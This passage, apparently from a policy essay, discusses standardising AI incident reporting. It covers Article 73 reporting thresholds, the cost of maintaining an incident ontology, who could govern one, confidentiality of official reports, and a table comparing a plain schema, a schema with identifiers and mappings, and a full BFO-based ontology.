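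Some thresholds depend on facts that nobody knows by the deadline. A disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is irreversible, but companies have only two days to report it. The Commission tells them to send an initial report if they aren't sure. If engineers restore the power station a month later, an editor has to withdraw the classification, because in OWL a new fact can't cancel an old conclusion. Giving each judgement a date avoids the problem, since a record that the company suspected a serious incident in March is still true after the repair.

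Finally, an event can be reportable because of the product involved. If an AI system is a medical device, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. Reports of physical injuries fall under the medical device rules instead. Anyone counting AI injuries in the EU would therefore have to combine at least two sets of official reports, which is a good argument for shared identifiers.

### Who would maintain a shared ontology?

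Writing an ontology may take less work than maintaining it. The expert who completed OntoADR's medical definitions needed about 23 minutes per term. At that rate, the 458 classes in the AI risk vocabularies AIRO and VAIR would take about 176 hours, or a little over a month of full-time work. The actual time would probably be higher, because OntoADR could borrow from an existing terminology and its expert didn't have to negotiate with anyone.

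Negotiation can take a long time. An OECD expert group discussed drafts of the 29-field framework, which contains no axioms, at four meetings between February and October 2024, and the framework came out in March 2025. A group that had to agree on several hundred logical definitions would need much longer, and would then have to keep revising them as rules and categories changed. In 2026, the EU changed the dates and some of the procedures in the AI Act, and US agencies introduced "control incident" as a new category.

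The OECD could plausibly maintain a vocabulary for AI incidents. The co-chairs of its expert group came from the European Commission, two US government bodies and a Slovenian research institute, and McGregor and Paeth of the AIID also contributed. But the OECD can only recommend a vocabulary. MedDRA lasted in medicine largely because regulators required it, and no regulator requires an ontology of AI incidents.

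The AIID could move faster because its editors control their own data, though it relies heavily on one editor. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, add that independent databases lack support from industry and government, and that most of the AIID's top contributors come from civil society. Of the nine safety-critical US industries they compared, eight had reporting systems beyond independent databases.

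Public money seems the most realistic source of funding for an ontology. Regulators and researchers would get most of the benefit from consistent data, while companies would do much of the work of supplying it. A common form would help a company that operates in the EU, California and New York, because it could enter the basic facts once and reuse them. Companies would gain much less from the axioms behind the form. A grant that pays only for the first version would not cover upkeep, which is the larger cost.

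Reporters also have reasons to be vague. Hoefer notes that a candid report can show what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which could help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Formal records could make this worse, because a lawyer can search thousands of them for the statement that a system's operation induced an injury far more easily than they can find the same admission in prose. If a form offers both "direct cause" and "contributing factor", many companies will probably choose the second.

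Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. Pilots, for example, might not report their own mistakes to an agency that could fine them. GovAI recommends trying out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Such protection would probably improve the data more than better definitions would.

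### Confidential reports

Most official reports will never reach the public databases. Mengesha and colleagues explain that reports under the AI Act go to different authorities, with no mandate to combine or publish them, and that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires public disclosure. The July 2026 changes help a little, because a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will usually report to the AI Office, which has to pass the relevant information to one national authority. It would help if both authorities used the same incident number.

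Linking reports is worthwhile when authorities can do it. Wei and Heim describe a US database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife that draws on more than ten reporting systems. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of its reports and added information to another 7% that other sources had also submitted. Without a way to recognise duplicates, the added information would have looked like separate collisions.

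Two authorities that can't show each other their reports can still publish totals. If one counts 12 deaths and the other counts 8 under the same definition, the combined number could be anything from 12 to 20, because some deaths may be in both totals. An ontology can make the definitions match, but it can't narrow that range. To narrow it, someone must be allowed to compare the individual reports, or at least their identifiers. Publishing the identifiers could break confidentiality, since a link to a public AIID record would reveal which company had reported.

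### Three options compared

An organisation that wants to make AI incident data more comparable has roughly three choices:

| | Plain schema | Schema with identifiers and mappings | Full BFO-based ontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people build | A form like the OECD's | The same form, numbers for incidents, companies and systems, and a public file of mappings | Classes under BFO, with axioms and a reasoner |
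| Main cost | Agreeing on the fields | Running a registry, matching records and updating the mappings | Writing and revising the axioms, and training people to use them |
| Main benefit | Totals within one collection | Totals across collections, with fewer duplicates | Inferences from several definitions at once, and checks for contradictions |
| Most likely failure | People use the same box for different things | The mappings go out of date | Few people outside the project use it |

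The plain schema takes the least work and is worth having in any case, because the other two depend on it. But on its own it leaves analysts with the same duplicates and free-text company names as before.

For public incident data, the middle option looks like the best balance of benefit and effort. Duplicate records, missing dates and unclear labels cause most of the difficulty in counting injuries across databases, and fixing them doesn't require a reasoner. The work is moderate because the AIID already has a registry of names and a mapping file needs only one row for each pair of categories. This option would be less useful if most serious incidents ended up in confidential reports.

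A full ontology makes more sense for a narrower project with stable definitions and trained staff. A group that studies injuries from AI medical devices, for instance, could reuse existing ontologies of anatomy and disease. A general database of AI incidents would have less to reuse, and its editors would have to apply distinctions on which even BFO experts often disagree.

Perset and colleagues warn that it would be costly to align reporting systems after countries have set them up. This is a strong argument for agreeing on fields and identifiers soon. If a report from 2027 doesn't specify which version of a model was running, the company may no longer have the logs by 2030. The case for agreeing on axioms soon is much weaker, because anyone can write them in 2030 and apply them to the 2027 reports.
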